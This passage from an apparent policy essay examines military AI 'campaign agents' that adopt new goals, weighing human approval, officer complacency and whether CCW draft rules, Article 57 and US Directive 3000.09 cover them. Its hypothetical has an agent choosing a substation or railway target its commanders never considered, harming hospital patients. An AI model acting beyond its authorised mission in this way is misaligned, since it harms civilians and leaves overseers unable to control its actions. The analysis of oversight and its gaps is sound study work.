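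Rehearsals could still miss rare plans. If the agent chose the substation in one run out of 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of never seeing that choice in 100 rehearsals, and a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it in 600. Real events would also differ from the simulation. A commander's directive would need to name a duty officer to make any decision it did not cover, just as patients often name someone to make decisions that their document does not cover.

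Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a method and leaves the specific legal limits to others. A directive would work best for choices whose legality depends on facts the staff can describe in advance. It could not settle whether civilian deaths from an unforeseen strike would be excessive, because nobody would yet know what the strike was meant to achieve.

### What would asking a human cost?

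Suppose the staff need 90 minutes to check the railway goal. An intelligence officer has to confirm who is on the trains, an engineer has to trace the power lines, and a lawyer and the commander have to weigh the result. If the first train leaves an hour after the agent alerts them, it will get away. That would be a real military disadvantage, and more soldiers may die at the river as a result.

The delay is smaller if the agent can keep working while it waits. It might send a drone to watch the line, prepare several possible strikes and continue with the bridges. It would also have spotted the trains and drafted a response within minutes, which might take a human staff far longer. So an agent that had to wait for approval of new goals could still be faster than the planning process it replaced.

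Lost communications make the choice harder. Deveraux notes that the rule on changing missions burdens units whose links may fail, and that an enemy who knew about the rule would have a reason to jam those links. An agent in a headquarters cannot return to base as a drone can, so the equivalent might be to adopt no new goals and order no further strikes until an officer could reach it. Letting it continue with strikes already approved would preserve some momentum, but the facts behind those approvals might have changed.

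The number of requests matters more than the length of any one delay. If the staff spent 90 minutes on each of 312 revisions, the work would take 468 hours. Finishing it in a 52-hour period would require nine teams working without a break. If only six revisions introduced a new goal or a new type of target, reviewing only those would take nine hours.

### Would the approval mean anything?

Critics of human approval argue that a person who faces hundreds of requests will approve them without properly reviewing them. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that constantly proposes new tasks for military units, so the number of tasks it proposes determines how much each officer has to check. Officers have the least time to check when the fighting is most intense. Once they approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

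Research on automation gives this objection considerable support. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people then notice failures later and recover from them less well. They also pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, so better software can make its supervisors worse at catching the remaining mistakes. The system's explanations do not always help, since a plausible one can make people trust a bad recommendation more. Much of this evidence comes from people supervising vehicles, ships and robots, so the size of these effects in a military headquarters is uncertain.

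One reply is to ask people less often. An officer who receives six requests in two days, each about a new kind of target, has a much better chance of thinking about them than one who receives 312. This works only if someone other than the agent defines which changes require a request.

Armed forces could also measure whether officers are really deciding. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. The rejection rate alone would be ambiguous, because an officer who approved 99 per cent of requests might be careless or supervising a very good system. A headquarters could find out which by occasionally inserting a proposal it knew to be unlawful, with safeguards to prevent anyone from carrying it out, much as airports test their staff with fake images of weapons. If officers approved a strike on a marked hospital, the force would know that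 it could not rely on their other approvals.

Deveraux would answer that last-minute approval was never the main source of control, and that the judgement should come earlier, when staff choose the targets and limits. This is persuasive for a weapon sent to destroy air-defence radars inside a marked area. It is less persuasive for the railway goal, which did not exist when staff did their planning. Unless the commander's limits already exclude the target, a person has to examine such a goal when it arises.

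That examination has to include the facts that make the target lawful. An officer who learned about the hospital, checked who was on the trains and compared other ways of stopping them would be doing much of what Article 57 requires before an attack. Approving the strike after seeing only "rail power supply, priority one" would not verify the target, even though the log would record that a human had authorised it.

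## Do existing treaties and draft rules cover such systems?

An officer's approval can also determine which rules apply. Rules on autonomous weapons cover systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. If the river agent proposes the substation as a target and an officer orders the strike, the agent looks like decision support and may fall outside those rules, even though its choices largely determined which civilians would lose power.

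The older treaties cover the use of campaign agents, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds the people who plan attacks, whatever tools they use. There is a gap in the rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, including a US directive and a draft that states have been working on at the United Nations since 2024.

### The definition of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument". The report is not binding, but it is the closest states have come to common rules.

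*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the definition in paragraph 25. The definition covers weapons and other technology that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The words "operating together" in the final text matter most for a campaign agent. Drafts from 2024 required an "integrated combination", which the advocacy group Article 36 (2025) feared might mean a single physical unit. A draft from June 2026 required "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains that this excluded equipment a weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final wording could also cover a loose network in which one machine gathers data, another chooses the target and a third fires,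 with the roles changing during the fighting. The Chair of the drafting group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new words meant much the same as the old ones, but Sari doubts it.

Sari does not discuss agents that set their own goals, but the network he describes closely resembles a campaign agent that directs drones. If he is right, the planning software could be part of the weapon system even though it is separate from the warhead.

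According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair recorded two understandings on the last day. The first is that whether a system falls within the definition depends on what it can do, not what it was designed for. The second is that a system falls within the definition if people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack. The table applies the definition and these understandings to the river.

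| How the force uses the agent | Does paragraph 25 cover it? |
|---|---|
| It drafts plans and has no link to any weapon | No |
| It proposes the substation, and an officer sends a piloted aircraft | Probably not |
| It could send targets straight to armed drones, but the force has switched on an approval step | Arguably yes, because capability counts |
| It sends the substation straight to armed drones | Probably yes |
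| It cuts the substation's power through a computer network, and patients die | Unclear, since the software may not count as a weapon |

The second and third cases could involve the same software, the same officer and the same few seconds of review. Applying the rules based on what a system can do makes it harder for a force to avoid them by adding an approval button. But the rules would still not cover an agent that cannot fire, even if officers nearly always accept its proposals.

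An earlier draft came closer to dealing with this. In July 2024 the definition was extended to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", which Article 36 (2024) welcomed as a way to close loopholes. That wording still applied only to weapons, so it might not have covered an agent that only advised a headquarters. Dividing the work between a system and a person could create another gap. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the Chair restored "identify" alongside "select and engage" in the December 2025 draft, despite concerns that this would narrow the definition. If a system must perform all three functions, the definition excludes one that identifies and selects targets while a person engages them.

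### Which provisions would reach an agent?

If the agent does fall within the definition, the provision most likely to restrict it is a prohibition in the July 2026 draft on using a system whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A commander who ordered only that no reserves should cross the river would struggle to show that they had anticipated a power cut at a hospital. But the prohibition refers to existing law, so a state that thought good test results were enough to satisfy that law could claim to have complied.

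The draft rules no longer include a wider ban. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, included a call for states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL", with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. In a United Nations transcript from 3 September 2026, the Chair explains that he removed a paragraph on such matters because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the draft does less to stop a state from building or selling an agent that nobody could use lawfully.

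The clause on the human role also changed. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by September the text referred to "control and human judgment". In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous control, whereas people could exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a system. Britain also supported the change. Bangladesh warned that allowing "indirect" control should not make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

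Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, citing air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The objection is convincing there, but less so for a 72-hour campaign in which an agent could keep working on the bridges while an officer considered the railway.

The ICRC offered a test that avoids some of this dispute. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. A commander could control the effects without watching every step if the agent could attack only named bridges, but it's hard to see how they could do so if it attacked a substation they had never considered.

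States also disagreed about the practical measures attached to the clause, which include limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Türkiye put on record that the measure in paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". If the authorised mission is to stop the reserves, switching targets from bridges to the railway may count as staying within it. The American rule that a weapon may not change its own mission may allow the switch for the same reason.

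Predictability was another point of dispute. Human Rights Watch objected in its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the Chair had dropped a requirement for effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft again contained such a requirement. Presenting the final report, the Chair described a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". That could be hard to meet for an agent whose plans vary from run to run, although a force might do so by limiting what the agent can do, without explaining how its model reasons.

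The rule that would restrict campaign agents most appeared in the Chair's earlier drafts, but the group left it out. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed this rule, which would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military objectives before a strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The rule would prohibit autonomous attacks on the substation, the railway and ordinary bridges, since these become military objectives only through location, purpose or use. The agent could still send drones against the reserves' armoured vehicles, provided it also respected a second proposed rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

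That limit would make a campaign agent much less useful to a commander. Its effect would also depend heavily on the definition, because a force could use an advisory agent to propose the same substation as a target and have a piloted aircraft bomb it.

### What the Review Conference decided

The elements went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate from the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members. Under the consensus rule, however, a few opponents could still block a negotiating mandate.

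Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two proposals made before the conference. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Jurist reports that states told the expert group to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The main positions were as follows.

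| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already governs these weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the states seeking a binding protocol |
| ICRC | Regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

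The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate diluted. Both descriptions seem fair. The group now has to draft an instrument, which was not its task before, but the states most opposed to binding rules can still refuse them in 2028.

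Even a binding protocol might not settle whether campaign agents are covered. Türkiye noted that paragraph 25 does not prejudge future understandings, so states could widen the definition or narrow it to exclude planning software.

### The separate discussions on military AI beyond weapons

Other diplomatic discussions cover decision-support software directly. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC submitted its paper on AI and human decision-making in response. A follow-up resolution in December 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in separate resolutions,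 such as *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which affirms that both IHL and human rights law apply to them.

REAIM, the series of meetings on responsible military AI, also takes the broader view. *Responsible by Design*, the guidance report its Global Commission published in September 2025, covers military AI as a whole, including software that supports decisions. In it, the commission asks states to build legal and ethical responsibility into systems from the beginning. The report is therefore more relevant to an advisory campaign agent than the weapons text is, and Davidovic relies on both, but it is not legally binding. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

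The talks that might produce binding rules concern weapons, so they would not cover a campaign agent that only advises. Other talks are broad enough to include such an agent, but they have produced only resolutions, principles and guidance. The same agent can come within the scope of the weapons talks if an engineer connects it to a drone.

### The American directive

The United States has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, is usually exempt from this review. It may still find possible targets, alert the operator to them and help to rank them.

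An agent that assigned the substation to armed drones as a target on its own would therefore seem to need senior review, but one that put it at the top of a list for an officer would not, as long as the officer's click counted as selecting the target. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not restrict an agent that shut down the same substation through a network. ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's programme for agents that attack computer systems, appears to be excluded for this reason.

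These definitions were debated in 2026, as the Pentagon hurried to put AI into weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update instead of a complete rewrite. Clearer definitions would not address Deveraux's complaint that commanders lacked guidance. For campaign agents, the most useful update would probably explain when choosing from a list prepared by software counts as selecting a target.

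The directive is also only policy, so a later administration can rewrite it, and the board that the January 2026 strategy set up may be able to waive parts of it. A treaty obligation would be much harder to set aside.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued that existing law is sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that international humanitarian law (IHL) fully applies to weapons using AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control helps to ensure compliance but states should choose its form. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding instrument, said that references to control and human judgement should create no standard beyond existing IHL.

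The argument for relying on existing law is stronger for campaign agents than its critics may expect. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whether software counts as a weapon or as decision support. They apply when an agent sends a drone, when it advises a general and when it shuts down a power grid in a way that amounts to an attack. A treaty with a narrow definition could encourage armed forces to treat everything the definition leaves out as permitted. A rigid ban might also prevent the use of an agent that finds a less harmful target than a tired staff would.

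Those who want new rules reply that the law assumes human decision-makers but does not specify what they must decide. Article 57 addresses the people who plan an attack, but it was written when only people could plan one. It does not specify how detailed an order must be, or whether a new intermediate goal needs a new human decision. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Panama had argued in the expert group that human control is also needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation.

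The ICRC shares parts of both views. It holds that existing law requires human judgement about a particular attack. But it also wants prohibitions that go beyond existing law, because it expects some autonomous weapons to put civilians at too much risk in practice. A state can therefore accept that IHL applies fully and still want a new treaty.

The disagreement matters most when states apply the same article to the same facts. Suppose one state thinks a commander took adequate precautions by testing the agent and limiting it to 50 kilometres and 72 hours, while another thinks a person had to verify the substation. Both can say that existing law suffices, but only one would permit the strike. The September elements do not clearly resolve this, because they allow several forms of control and leave room for argument about how broad an authorised mission may be. To resolve it, a rule would have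 to state which changes to a plan need a person's decision, and apply whether the software fired the weapon or only recommended the target.
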